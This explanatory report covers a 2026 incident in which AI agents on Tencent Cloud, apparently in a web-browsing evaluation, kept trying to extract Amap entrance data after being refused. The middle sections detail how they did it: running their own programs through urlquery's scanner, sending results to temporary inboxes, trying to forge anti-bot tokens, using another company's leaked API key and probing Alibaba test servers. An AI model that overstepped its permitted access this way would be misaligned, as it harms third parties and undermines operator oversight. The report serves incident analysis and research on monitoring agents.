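# The AI agents on Tencent Cloud that tried to get round Amap's restrictions, and Tencent's response (2026)

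## What happened, and what a reader needs to know first

From 28 September to 8 October 2026, a large group of AI agents running on Tencent's cloud platform tried to look up facts about Chinese parks, zoos, museums and hospitals on Amap, the map service of Tencent's rival Alibaba. Amap turns away automated programs, and many of the agents it turned away looked for another route to the same data. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, counted more than 2,600 attempts, most of which failed. The researchers belong to the Swarmchasers, an independent group that published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running, and the full report on 14 October. Tencent acknowledged the activity on 16 October. It said it was using the agents to evaluate third-party models and had not intended them to browse the web in this way.

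### The companies and the researchers

Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and rents out computing capacity through Tencent Cloud. Customers run their own programs there, so the agents' presence on the platform did not by itself show who had sent them. The company's AI unit, Hunyuan, develops a family of models of the same name, often shortened to Hy. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report, ranks the unit among China's leading model developers, competing with the in-house teams of Alibaba and ByteDance. Hunyuan published Tencent's statement about the agents in a post on X. Alibaba declined to comment.

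Amap, known in Chinese as Gaode, is roughly China's equivalent of Google Maps. It has nearly 1 billion monthly active users, according to Alibaba, which cites the research firm QuestMobile. Because so many people navigate with it, Amap can show what percentage of the visitors heading for a place go to each entrance. For Beijing's World Park, for example, one of the agents' programs retrieved figures of 41% for the east gate and 25% for the south gate on 5 October. Most of the agents were trying to get this kind of percentage, the *entrance share*.

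Amap builds products on this sort of data, trivial as it may look, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) points out in *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026). Amap ranks local businesses by how many users navigate to them, and it recently opened a platform that offers AI agents information on more than 80 million places. Tencent and Alibaba are also building assistants for everyday errands, Tencent's in WeChat and Alibaba's in its Qwen app, and these assistants need local information. TMTPost adds that none of this shows that Tencent meant to take Alibaba's data. Each agent looked up a single place, which would be an unusual way to copy a database.

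The Swarmchasers are eight people from different parts of the world. Some work at small AI firms, and some publish under pseudonyms. They met in early October 2026 at a hackathon (a short, intensive programming event) on "AI Swarm Dynamics", where participants came to build tools for tracking AI agents that misbehave on the open internet.

### One question, from task to refusal

The agents' original questions were ordinary ones, and Amap's public pages held the answers, according to *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026) from the news site Guancha (观察者网). For example, a person can open Chengdu Zoo's page on Amap and see which gate most users navigate to.

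An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web reader or a code runner and choosing each step based on the result of the last. A *run* is one agent's work on one question, from start to finish. The run on Chengdu Zoo dealt only with the zoo, while other runs worked on other places at the same time. Outsiders know the questions mainly from what the agents looked for.

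The runs were part of an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do. The model had to find answers by browsing the live web rather than a stored copy. 钛媒体 argues that an entrance share is close to an ideal question for such a test. The answer is one exact number, so it is easy to grade. Only Amap has the number, so a model can hardly recall it from training or find it through a search engine. But this also means the model can get the number only from Amap, which does not allow access by programs.

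To reach Amap, an agent's request has to leave the *sandbox*, the closed computing environment in which the agent's code runs. Operators use sandboxes so that a faulty or harmful program can damage only what is inside. Traffic leaves through an *outbound proxy*, a server between the sandbox and the internet that can log or block requests. When the Swarmchasers later exchanged messages with some of the agents, one described being in a restricted Tencent sandbox that had no direct connection to the internet and a proxy in between. Models are often wrong about their own circumstances, so this description is weak evidence on its own, but the Swarmchasers had already seen requests arriving from Tencent Cloud through a proxy.

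Amap screens requests with *anti-bot protection*, a set of checks that distinguish people's browsers from automated programs. Its pages rely on the visitor's browser to produce session cookies and security tokens, small pieces of data that mark a visit as genuine. If the traffic looks suspicious, the visitor must also solve a captcha. A person using an ordinary browser barely notices most of this. An agent that fetches the page with a simple program fails the checks and gets back a login screen, an anti-bot notice, or the frame of the page with the data missing.

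When Amap refused, the agent could stop and report that it had found no answer. The operator would then have learned something about the limits of its test. In many runs, the agent instead carried on through public web services that keep records.

### How outsiders came to see it

The most important of these services was *urlquery*, which lets security researchers check a suspicious link without opening it themselves. A user submits a web address, and urlquery opens it in its own browser and publishes a record of what happened, called a *scan report*. An agent confined to a sandbox can therefore use urlquery as a browser that runs code on someone else's machine. The agents tried to read Amap's pages by submitting small programs of their own, which urlquery's browser then ran.

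The programs then had to send the result back. Some wrote it into the title of the page, which appeared in the scan report. Others sent it to a *temporary inbox*, a disposable web address that stores whatever is sent to it. Programmers use these inboxes to test whether their software sends the right messages. The agents created their own to collect results, and the Swarmchasers were able to read several of them.

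Researchers have learned to look for agents on urlquery because agents often leave traces there. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники в США відстежують китайський «флот агентів» зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, explains that agents commonly use the service to load sites they cannot reach directly, and that the same method had earlier exposed long-running activity by OpenAI's agents. The discovery was therefore only partly due to chance, although 钛媒体 attributes it entirely to chance. The Swarmchasers had no reason to expect Amap, but they had good reason to search urlquery. On the evening of the discovery, they were counting which websites people and programs had submitted to urlquery most often, and Amap's address had suddenly risen to the top of the list. The scan reports led them to the temporary inboxes, and the inboxes led them to Tencent Cloud addresses in Hong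 Kong. They posted their preliminary report at the hackathon the next day.

The Swarmchasers' evidence is skewed towards runs in which the agent persisted, because an agent that requested a page directly from Amap, was refused and gave up would have left no trace on urlquery. Tencent's proxy could have logged such a run, and Amap's servers might have, but the Swarmchasers had access to neither.

### "Fleet", "swarm" and "rogue"

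The preliminary report, *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), uses *fleet* for many agents that work in parallel on the same kind of task with no sign of communication between them. In a *swarm*, the agents coordinate. The group decided early on that it had not found a swarm, although its name suggests swarms. TechCrunch's early coverage, excerpted in Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026), kept to the distinction.

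The incident matters because a swarm of AI agents had broken into a company's systems a few months before. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), the announcement of a later event, the agents found a shared directory, turned it into a message board and split up the work. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though no single agent had instructions to do any of this. The research organisation METR, which investigated, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

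Perez and colleagues found no shared channel among the agents around Amap, and no moment when the agents changed their methods together. Some programs did reappear in different places in nearly the same form, but each copy came after urlquery had published the original, so an agent could have taken it from the public record without another agent sending it.

Eicher and colleagues are mostly cautious, saying they found no evidence that the agents coordinated in real time. Elsewhere in the same report they write that the agents "were not interested in coordinated action", which cannot be established from scan records. Their explanation for why the runs looked so alike is more modest and plausible. The agents had the same goals and presumably the same architecture, and similar systems facing the same obstacle will often try similar things.

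*Rogue* is the more misleading of the group's terms because it suggests a machine with plans of its own. The Swarmchasers use it for agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in an unintended way, and they state that neither implies that the agent is scheming. Headlines were less precise. 观察者网 used the Chinese word for a prison break in its title, although its article reported no evidence that the agents had escaped Tencent's sandbox or entered Amap's internal systems. An agent can be rogue under the Swarmchasers' definition without escaping. For example, an agent that stays in its sandbox and sends all its traffic through the operator's proxy is still rogue if it tries another company's leaked access key to answer a question about a park.

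### Chronology

The times below are in UTC, eight hours behind China.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | First batch of 20 Amap scans on urlquery, from 20:57, all for the Summer Palace in Beijing |
| 4 October | Busiest day, with 1,810 scan reports; the Swarmchasers publish their preliminary report |
| 5 October | Scans pause after 04:11 and resume at 12:00 |
| 8 October | Last recorded activity |
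| 14 October | The Swarmchasers publish their full report |
| 16 October | Tencent issues its statement |

The start is a little less clear than the table suggests. On 28 September, more than two hours before that first batch, someone or something began saving Amap pages for the same early places in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Perez and colleagues also list a single Amap scan from 25 August, which had no label connecting it to the rest. Activity fell to only four scans in total over 2 and 3 October, then peaked on the 4th.

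At 03:33 on 5 October, a third party, neither the agents nor the Swarmchasers, posted a note in one of the agents' inboxes. It cited the preliminary report and told the operator to change its infrastructure. The scans paused 38 minutes later, but the timing alone doesn't show why. The pause may have been related to the publicity, the schedule of the test or something else. An operator who had read the note and wanted to hide would surely have abandoned that inbox. But when the agents came back, they mostly returned to places they had left unfinished, and by early afternoon their programs were sending results to the same inbox, which still held the note. They created new inboxes only after it had reached its limit of 50 requests.

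Tencent made its statement on Friday 16 October, although some summaries date it to November. The Straits Times carried the Reuters story that day and gave the same date for the statement. The News International's *China’s Tencent warns AI agents aren’t browsing the web as expected* (2026), also published that day, says Tencent made the disclosure "on Friday".

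## What the public scan records show

Most of what outsiders know about the size and timing of the activity comes from urlquery's scan reports. Each report lists the submitted address, the time of the scan, and the requests urlquery's browser made while the page was open. Agents often put a whole program in the address, so the report preserved the program too. The reports do not show who submitted an address.

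### How Amap came to stand out

Eleven days before the discovery, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had published a study of these reports, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The team, led by the research lab Transluce, collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026. In one case from 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a program of its own into a web address. A person checking a suspicious link has no reason to do this. The team released its data and encouraged others to keep looking.

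One of the Swarmchasers had already built a tool for analysing urlquery traffic, according to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026). The ranking that exposed the fleet put Amap first for 4 October. Before the fleet appeared, Perez and colleagues found only one scan, on 25 August. Because there was so little ordinary traffic, nearly all the later scans, including the unlabelled ones, probably came from the same source.

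A ranking like this only picks up activity concentrated on one site. If the agents had needed facts from several hundred websites, the same number of scans might have gone unnoticed. It also helped the researchers that agents, as Сизов notes, tend to use the same methods and make little effort to hide.

The ranking could not show that AI agents were responsible, since an ordinary scraper (a program that automatically collects data from websites) can also produce a lot of traffic. 岳 (2026), in *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图*, a story for the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives the researchers' reasons for thinking they were agents. The scans returned to the same place many times in a short period, using changing methods, whereas a scraper would more typically work through a long list of places and send the same request for each. The scans also seemed aimed at answering specific questions, with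 no sign of a bulk download.

### The count for each day

| Date (UTC) | Scan reports | Places | Scans per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 29 September | 3 | not given | not given |
| 30 September | 144 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 October | 67 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 2 October | 0 | 0 | none |
| 3 October | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 October | 1,810 | 213 | 8.5 |
| Total | 2,048 | 216 | 9.5 |

The daily figures come from the timeline that Perez and colleagues published, except for the 3 scans on 29 September, which come from a separate table in the same report. That table counts submissions to urlquery in six-hour blocks, and its totals are higher. It has 150 for 30 September, where the timeline has 144, and 90 by 18:00 on 1 October, where the timeline has 67 for the whole day. The table covers every address under Amap's two domains, so it probably includes some submissions that the timeline leaves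 out. Mixing the two sources seems harmless here, because the daily figures add up to 2,048, the same total that FintecDaily gives for the period, along with the figure of 216 places.

A single day, 4 October, accounts for 88% of the scans. The number of places scanned rose from 9 on 30 September to 213 on 4 October, apparently because someone had given the agents many more questions. The agents do not seem to have become more persistent, since the average number of scans per place fell from about 16 to about 8. This would fit a small trial followed by the main test, though the counts alone can't confirm it. All but 3 of the 216 places in the records were scanned on 4 October, including nearly all the earlier ones.

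An average of 8.5 scans is a poor guide to any single run. One agent may have given up after a single scan while another submitted dozens of programs. Several runs may also have worked on the same place.

The fleet was also smaller at any one time than the daily total suggests. Perez and colleagues found that 4 to 8 runs were usually active at once on 4 October, with a peak of 14. In the busiest hour the agents worked on 51 places. With at most 14 runs active at a time, each place received on average no more than about 16 minutes of work in that hour. The estimate is rough, because a run is visible on urlquery only between its first scan and its last. But it suggests that new runs started as old ones finished, rather than hundreds of agents working at once.

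### Why the published totals differ

News stories about the fleet give totals from about 2,000 to more than 35,000. The totals differ mostly because they measure different things and have different cutoff dates.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Scan reports on Amap places | To 4 October | FintecDaily |
| 2,599 | Submissions to urlquery involving any Amap domain | To 5 October | 岳 |
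| More than 2,600 | Attempts to extract data | 28 September to 8 October | Eicher and colleagues |
| 2,818 | Attempts recorded | 28 September to 8 October | The Straits Times |
| At least 35,300 | Network requests to Amap | To 5 October | 岳 |

The difference between 2,048 and 2,599 is probably because the larger figure includes scans from 5 October and seems to be based on the broader definition, which covers any address on Amap's domains.

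The figures "more than 2,600" and 2,818 are consistent. The rounder number may come from an earlier or stricter count. If the 2,818 attempts are defined the same way as the 2,599 submissions, about 220 came after the earlier cut-off, which would be plausible for the last few days of a fleet already past its peak.

The figure of 35,300 counts network requests. When urlquery opens a page, its browser also requests the scripts, images and pieces of map that the page needs, so one scan can set off dozens of requests that no agent chose individually. The first 20 submissions, on the evening of 28 September, produced 1,833 requests, or about 92 each. The average over the whole period to 5 October was about 14 per submission.

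The number of requests is a poor measure of how hard the agents were trying. On the evening of 30 September, Perez and colleagues counted 115 submissions, almost six times as many as in the first batch, but these produced only 1,429 requests. By the afternoon of 1 October, the average had fallen to between 4 and 5 requests per submission. One likely reason is that a refusal notice loads far fewer files than a full map page. The agents were also changing their approach. The first 20 submissions all went directly to Amap, but by the afternoon of 1 October, 13 of 25 were what Perez and colleagues call "carrier" submissions, apparently pages carrying the agents' own programs. A program that fetches one piece of data makes far fewer requests than a browser loading a whole map.

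Some of the Chinese coverage missed these distinctions. FintecDaily gives the figure of 35,000 for all eleven days, although 岳 dates it to 5 October. FintecDaily also says that Amap blocked the great majority of the requests, but The Straits Times reports that the researchers found most of the *attempts* failed or returned anti-bot pages, login screens or blank results. A failed attempt can include many successful requests, such as those for the images on a login page. The counts of scans or attempts are therefore a better guide than the count of requests to how much work the agents did.

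### Evidence on coordination

To coordinate, the agents would have needed a way to exchange information. Perez and colleagues found no case of an agent reading back a temporary inbox, which was an obvious candidate, and they found no other shared channel.

The missing read-backs are weaker evidence than they may seem, because an agent can open an inbox without going through urlquery. An agent that sends a result to an inbox presumably opens that inbox afterwards to see the answer, so some reading probably took place out of the researchers' view. They would have had the same difficulty seeing an agent open another run's inbox.

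Runs on different places used the same inbox at least once. On 5 October, programs working on Beijing Wildlife Park sent their results to an inbox that the fleet had previously used for another place. Copying could explain this, because a copied program keeps the inbox address written into it. The first new program after that day's pause was nearly identical to one that had retrieved an entrance share on 4 October.

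Every copy appeared after urlquery had published the original, so the copying doesn't show that the agents were working together. An earlier copy would have pointed to a private channel. But this test could easily miss one, because if urlquery publishes a report soon after the scan, even a program passed on privately would usually appear after the original was public.

The agents may also have written similar programs independently. Eicher and colleagues think the agents shared inputs, which could mean, for example, that they all started from the same instructions.

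The timing of changes in method is more informative, because it doesn't depend on finding a communication channel between the agents. If one agent had found a good method and told the others, many runs should have switched to it at about the same time. Perez and colleagues saw no such switch. This counts against real-time coordination, although the agents had few successes to share. Only two runs are known to have retrieved entrance shares on 4 October, by far the busiest day.

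The absence of messages on urlquery doesn't rule out that the agents communicated elsewhere. In an earlier case, Cable and colleagues linked some of the older urlquery activity to a swarm that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, and whose other traces were on a wiki. They based the link on shared targets, similar tactics and timing, including a collapse in both the scans and the wiki activity on the same day. Someone who had looked only at urlquery would have seen many agents working on similar questions and could easily have missed the wiki. The Swarmchasers read inboxes as well as urlquery scans, but they could still have missed a separate meeting place.

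Even so, "fleet" is the better word on this evidence. Parallel runs of the same test, with some copying from public records, are enough to explain everything the researchers saw. Tencent, which could check its own systems, also reported finding no coordination.

### What the records leave out

Agents used services other than urlquery to reach websites. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that agents had sent requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can save a page on demand. A count of urlquery scans would miss those requests unless the agent used both services. The agents trying to get round Amap's restrictions also used web readers and translation services, and on 5 October they started using several more public services to store or send data. The public record of urlquery scans is also incomplete because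 urlquery does not publish private scans. In their first report, Cable and colleagues warned that they could not rule out successful hacking attempts in those scans.

Some records also expire, so FintecDaily describes the 2,048 scans as a minimum. More records might be missing from the early days than from 4 October, which the researchers examined almost immediately, but no one has published an estimate of how many are missing.

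The agents may also have done work unrelated to Amap. On 30 September, two inboxes created from Tencent Cloud received data from work on an unrelated statistics app, according to Perez and colleagues, although FintecDaily writes that the fleet carried out only one task, finding the most popular entrance. The Amap questions may therefore have been a small part of a larger test. The scan records contain no list of the test's questions, so they can't show what share led to workarounds. The 213 places would make up most of a test with 250 questions but only about 2% of one with 10,000, in which case the great majority of runs might have caused no trouble.

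There is a smaller risk of overcounting. Once the preliminary report was public, curious readers and other people's agents could scan Amap pages too. The researchers sometimes had to infer that a run belonged to the fleet. For example, a run that retrieved figures for the Shanghai Museum on 6 October had no label or inbox linking it to the others. This uncertainty hardly affects the count for 4 October, since the report came out only that day, but it matters more for the totals through 8 October.

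The reports also don't reliably show whether an attempt worked. The table from Perez and colleagues lists 18 successful responses for the first 20 submissions, based on the status code the web server sent with each reply. But a server can send the same code with a login screen or an anti-bot notice, so the researchers had to check whether the responses contained the actual data.

Some results contained the data the agents were looking for. Those for Chengdu Zoo listed 71% of visitors at the north gate, 23% at the east gate and 6% at the south-east gate. But The Straits Times reports that the researchers could not determine whether an agent had read a result like this or completed its task. An agent might have retrieved the right percentage and then run out of time, or overlooked it and guessed. Its final answer would be in the operator's logs.

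## What the agents did when Amap refused them

The researchers decoded 426 of the programs that the agents submitted to urlquery. About 190 refer to Alibaba's anti-bot library, the software behind many of Amap's checks, and 182 refer to the security tokens that mark a visit as genuine. 观察者网, 钛媒体 and the Russian site SecurityLab, in *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами* (Antipov, 2026), all give these figures. All three rely on the Swarmchasers' full report, so their agreement makes a copying error unlikely but does not independently confirm the counts.

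A program that refers to the library didn't necessarily tamper with it. Amap's own pages presumably load the library, so a program could refer to it just because it handled one of those pages. The programs that refer to the library and those that refer to the tokens probably overlap a good deal, because the library generates the tokens. Depending on the overlap, between 45% and 87% of the decoded programs refer to the library, the tokens or both.

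The 426 programs also make up only about a sixth of the recorded attempts. In many of the others, the agent gave urlquery the address of an Amap page, so there was no program to decode. The agents submitted almost nothing but such addresses until the evening of 30 September, when the first programs appeared.

Each run dealt with its own question, so the change doesn't show that an agent was learning from its failures. The runs on 1 October may have used a different model from the earlier ones, or copied programs from urlquery's public record. The published counts also don't show whether a typical run started with mild methods and moved on to more serious ones.

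### From cached copies to test servers

The table below orders the types of workaround from the closest to an ordinary lookup to the furthest from it. The rows can't be added up to a total because they count different things and one attempt can appear in more than one row.

| What the agents did | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read Amap pages through web readers and translation services | 14 calls to one web reader on 4 October, for 7 places | Produced the five known entrance shares |
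| Ran their own programs in urlquery's browser | 426 decoded programs | Mostly failed unless combined with a web reader |
| Tampered with Amap's security tokens | About 190 programs refer to the anti-bot library, 182 to the tokens | No evidence of success |
| Used API keys they had found in public | 7 scan reports | One set returned real data about a place |
| Tried development and pre-production servers | 57 scan reports, 30 places, 4 server addresses | No recorded response |

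钛媒体 ranks the methods in almost the same order but puts the borrowed browser first. Reading a copy seems milder, since people often use web readers and translation sites for pages they could open themselves. 观察者网 also treats reading a copy as the more conventional method.

A web reader fetches a page and returns its text, sometimes from a stored copy. A translation site also fetches the page itself, so Amap receives the request from the translation company rather than the agent. The figure of 14 calls comes from 钛媒体's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, a second article on the same Chinese site. Some programs accepted copies up to 30 days old, which suggests that the agents did not need live data. Old copies could have made the agents' results less accurate, however, if visitors' habits had changed since the reader stored the page.

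An agent could use urlquery's browser by submitting the address of an Amap page, which is roughly how the service is meant to be used, even if the agent doesn't suspect the link. It could also submit its own program, which meant using a security tool as a free computer. Neither approach got the agents much data, because Amap mostly withheld it from urlquery's browser too.

After looking for other routes, the agents began trying to defeat Amap's token check itself. Some programs tried to capture tokens that a page had generated, while others tried to make their own. Amap rejected the tokens the programs made, according to 钛媒体, and the researchers found no evidence that any of the tampering worked. The programs were meant to make automated requests look like genuine visits, so it is hard to see them as a clumsy form of ordinary browsing.

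Amap offers a data service for other companies' apps, and each request must carry an *API key*, a code that identifies a registered or paying user. The seven scan reports with keys include three requests about Lizhi Park, each made with different credentials. One used a key that Amap publishes for use in browsers, but its quota had run out. Another used a key from a 2022 tutorial, and Amap refused it. The third used a key and security code that another company had exposed in public program code. Amap accepted these and returned details of the park, photographs and the positions of its entrances.

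Those results do not include the percentage of visitors at each entrance. If the agent working on Lizhi Park needed that figure, it still did not have it after using another company's credentials. But it may have had a different task, such as counting the park's entrances. 观察者网 mentions that some agents had to count a site's entrances, and a list of entrance positions would be enough for that.

Pre-production servers, which companies use to test new versions of their software before release, aren't meant for the public and can be less well protected than the finished product. The addresses of some of Alibaba's could be found in public network information. One of the four that the agents tried led to a part of the network that Alibaba uses internally and outsiders normally can't reach. 钛媒体 reports no recorded reply from any of the four, while 观察者网 says the researchers could not determine whether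 the servers had returned a valid response.

More runs tried the test servers than used keys. Each run dealt with a single place, so the 57 reports on 30 places came from at least 30 runs. At most seven runs used keys, as far as the scan records show. Copying may partly explain the difference, because a program that contained a server address could spread through urlquery's public record. Together, the keys and the test servers account for at most 64 reports, or about 2.5% of the recorded attempts.

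It is debatable whether the servers belong at the far end of the list. An agent has no business looking in a company's test system, but these agents apparently found nothing there. The agent with the leaked key obtained data through someone else's account, which is more serious if the cases are judged by what happened and not by what the agents might have reached.

### How often the agents succeeded

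钛媒体's second article sorts 2,372 sampled scan reports by what the browser showed at the end. The reports cover the period up to 17:42 UTC on 4 October. The sample is larger than the earlier count of 2,048 scans of Amap places, so it must use a broader definition.

| Final page | Share of sampled reports |
|---|---|
| Empty Amap frame, with a "no data" message or a login screen | 45% |
| Blank page | 24% |
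| Page written by the agent | 13% |
| Captcha | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Only the empty frames and the captchas, which together make up half of the sample, are clear refusals. A blank page could be a failure or a program that displayed nothing and sent its result to an inbox. A page written by the agent is equally hard to judge from a screenshot.

urlquery's browser made at least 35,300 requests to Amap, and only 1,676 of them (less than 5%) directly received a response with a success code. Many of those responses were captcha pages.

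The researchers found five runs that had retrieved entrance shares:

| Date (UTC) | Place | What the agent retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Chengdu Zoo | North gate 71%, east gate 23%, south-east gate 6% |
| 4 October | One other place | Entrance shares |
| 5 October, 13:51 | Beijing Wildlife Park | Main gate 26% |
| 5 October, 15:50 | World Park, Beijing | East gate 41%, south gate 25%, and smaller shares for other gates |
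| 6 October, 01:59 | Shanghai Museum | Entrance shares; the link to the fleet is an inference |

The dates come from Perez and colleagues, whose timeline puts two of the five successes on 4 October and three over the next two days. 钛媒体's second article seems to place all five on 4 October. Agents worked on more than 200 places, including Beijing's Tongren Hospital and Wuhan Botanical Garden, so the known successes cover about 2% of them.

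The three shares for Chengdu Zoo add up to 100%, so the agent could see that the north gate was the busiest. The 26% for Beijing Wildlife Park's main gate was not enough to show whether that gate was the most popular. If the park's shares add up to 100%, the main gate could be the most popular only if there were at least four entrances, and the agent would have needed the other figures to be sure.

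According to 钛媒体, all five runs got their data through a web reader. The second article says that almost all the successes did. The agents seldom used the reader on urlquery, and most of their visible effort went into methods that the researchers never saw work. On 4 October they scanned 213 places but called the reader for only 7, and got entrance shares for two of those.

Some agents may have succeeded in ways the researchers could not see. If the sandbox allowed an agent to contact a web reader directly, the agent could have got its answer without using urlquery. The five runs also cover only entrance shares. On 7 October an agent with a different question, about the number of entrance labels at a tourist site, told the researchers that their figure of six matched one from its own independent channel. An agent's statement is weak evidence, but it suggests that at least one run had found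 an answer by a route that isn't on the list.

### Whether the agents bypassed Amap's protection

Eicher and colleagues write that the agents tried to bypass anti-bot protections, "sometimes successfully". The summary of Udinmwen's TechRadar story, *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud reach* (2026), says without qualification that they "bypassed website restrictions". But Antipov writes that no successful bypass has been confirmed, although the agents obtained some data from copies stored by a web reader.

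These accounts differ mainly over what "bypass" means. Bypassing a check can mean defeating it, which here would mean getting Amap to accept an automated program as a person's browser. The agents tried this by tampering with the tokens, but there is no evidence that they succeeded. Bypassing can also mean reaching the data without having to pass the check. The five successful runs did this, because the web reader dealt with Amap and the agent received only the text.

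The leaked key doesn't fit either meaning very well. Amap's data service is built for programs, so there was no anti-bot check to defeat. Amap restricted who could use the account, and the agent broke that restriction by using another company's credentials. Among the acts that produced real data, this is the clearest case of an agent getting through a restriction instead of round it. But the key was a single set of credentials, and it did not open the pages that Amap's anti-bot protection guarded.

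钛媒体's second article describes the agents as mostly going around Amap's restrictions rather than breaking through them. This is a fair account of what worked, but it understates what the agents tried, since many of the decoded programs refer to the tokens or the library that generates them. The agents would probably have used a forged token if Amap had accepted one.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had entered Amap's internal systems, but they were working from public scan records and inboxes. Alibaba's logs would be more reliable evidence of whether a token had worked or a test server had replied, but Alibaba has not published them.

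钛媒体 notes that the agents sent their traffic through the operator's own proxy throughout, and nothing indicates that they broke out of Tencent's sandbox. But the sandbox may have looked more restrictive than it was, because the agents could use an outside browser through urlquery without escaping. An operator who checked only for escapes would have missed this.

### The harm done

Alibaba seems to have lost very little. A few tens of thousands of requests over a week are negligible for a service of Amap's size, and 钛媒体 considers data collected this way almost worthless commercially.

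岳 reports that Ethan Elasky, one of the Swarmchasers, said the agents did not appear to have broken into other systems. A person familiar with the matter told 岳 that nothing abnormal had happened and that the agents had not tried to attack or hack anything. Elasky's statement fits the evidence, but the second claim is harder to accept because some of the agents tried, unsuccessfully, to forge security tokens.

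The agents used the resources of companies that had nothing to do with the test. urlquery ran their programs, and web readers, translation sites and inbox providers carried their traffic. No published account gives a figure for this use, which was probably small. If Amap traced unwanted requests to a web reader or translation site, it could block the whole service, and people with ordinary reasons to use it would lose access to Amap's pages.

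The company that owned the leaked key has the strongest complaint. Requests made with a key normally count against its owner's quota or bill, and the researchers could not find out who paid for these. The visible requests can hardly have cost much, because there were so few scan reports. Any requests the agents sent without urlquery would add to the bill but would not appear in the public records.

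The company had been careless, since Amap recommends keeping the security codes on a company's own servers. Its carelessness didn't give others permission to use them, and outsiders do not know whether the agents' instructions allowed it. The agents also made the leak worse by putting the credentials into programs that urlquery then published, so copies are now in public scan reports. Deleting the key from the original code would no longer protect the company, which would have to cancel it and get a new one.

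## What the network traces show about who ran the agents

urlquery's scan reports don't show who submitted an address, so the Swarmchasers looked for the operator through the agents' temporary inboxes. The inboxes led them to Tencent, but to call the agents "Tencent's" could mean three different things:

- The agents' code ran on Tencent's cloud, as any paying customer's program might.
- It ran in a sandbox that Tencent had built for its own use.
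- A particular team at Tencent operated it.

The network traces are very good evidence for the first claim, fairly good evidence for the second, and poor evidence for the third.

### From the scans to Tencent Cloud

The researchers could open some of the inboxes and see the network address of the computer that had created each one. Public registers list which company holds each address. On 4 October, Perez and colleagues traced 14 of 15 readable inboxes to Tencent Cloud, at addresses in Hong Kong. By 5 October the count was 17 out of 17, according to FintecDaily.

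The one exception in the first count is missing from the second, so the second can't simply be the first with newer inboxes added. The researchers may have decided that this inbox belonged to someone else, or they may have traced it to Tencent Cloud. The fleet created one new inbox on 5 October and four more on 6 October, all from Tencent Cloud.

A network address is hard to fake when the sender needs a reply, because the reply goes to whatever address the sender gives. So the agents' code, or at least the part that created the inboxes, almost certainly ran on Tencent's cloud. But Tencent, a customer renting a server there, or an intruder who had broken into a customer's server would all have left the same trace. The location in Hong Kong also does little to identify who ran the agents, because a cloud customer can rent a server far from home.

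The inboxes also cover only part of the fleet. There were 17 inboxes, compared with 216 places in the scan records, and programs that wrote their results into page titles did not need one. For many runs, the link to Tencent therefore depends on how closely they resembled the runs with inboxes.

OpenAI would have been an obvious suspect, since researchers had already found its agents using urlquery. Perez and colleagues note that the first batch of Amap scans came three days after OpenAI disclosed that it had paused tool use for its most capable models. The pause did not cover OpenAI's weaker models, so the timing did not rule it out. The inboxes were much better evidence that OpenAI was not responsible, because it had no apparent reason to run its tests from a Chinese competitor's cloud.

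### The proxy and the certificate

Some requests reached the inboxes directly from the agents' sandbox rather than through urlquery's browser. FintecDaily reports that every such request carried a *Via* header, a line that a proxy adds to show it has passed a request on. The header ended with the name "hysandbox-ats". The last three letters stand for Apache Traffic Server, a widely used proxy program. The name alone proved little, because whoever installs the program can choose it, "sandbox" is a common word, and "hy" could stand for many names.

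The researchers then found a matching name in a certificate, the digital document a web server uses to prove that it belongs to a given domain. On 18 August, almost six weeks before the first batch of scans, Tencent had obtained a certificate covering every address that ends in hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com. Issuers grant such certificates only to applicants who can show that they control the domain. A customer could have chosen the name "hysandbox" for a proxy, but would have needed Tencent's cooperation to get this certificate.

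The match is between two names, and nothing published shows that the proxy used an address covered by the certificate. Someone could have copied the name from Tencent's domain to throw suspicion on the company, but that would be an elaborate trick for something as minor as zoo entrances. The traces also can't rule out a more plausible explanation, that Tencent rented out hysandbox as a service. An outside customer's agents would then have carried the same proxy name, and the certificate would still have been Tencent's.

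Agents also used the sandbox for other work. Requests with the same proxy name arrived in the two inboxes connected with the unrelated statistics app, apparently about cancer. According to 钛媒体's second article, the researchers saw agents use this sandbox for different tasks on at least six days. Hysandbox therefore looks like a general facility rather than something built for the Amap questions. Several teams may have shared it, which makes it harder to identify a team from the sandbox.

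The agent that told the researchers about its restricted sandbox on 7 October called it "Tencent hysandbox". It may have been repeating the preliminary report, which had published both names three days earlier, since it had presumably found the researchers' message service through hidden text on that report's page. In the exchange that Eicher and colleagues published, the agent also described its proxy as a "man in the middle", meaning one that decrypts traffic and encrypts it again. This fits the traces, because a proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a header. If the description is accurate, the proxy's owner could have read everything the agents sent.

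### The date in the labels

The agents attached short labels to many of their scans, and some labels included a date. Perez and colleagues found that dated labels written late in the UTC day carried the date in China, where the next day begins at 16:00 UTC.

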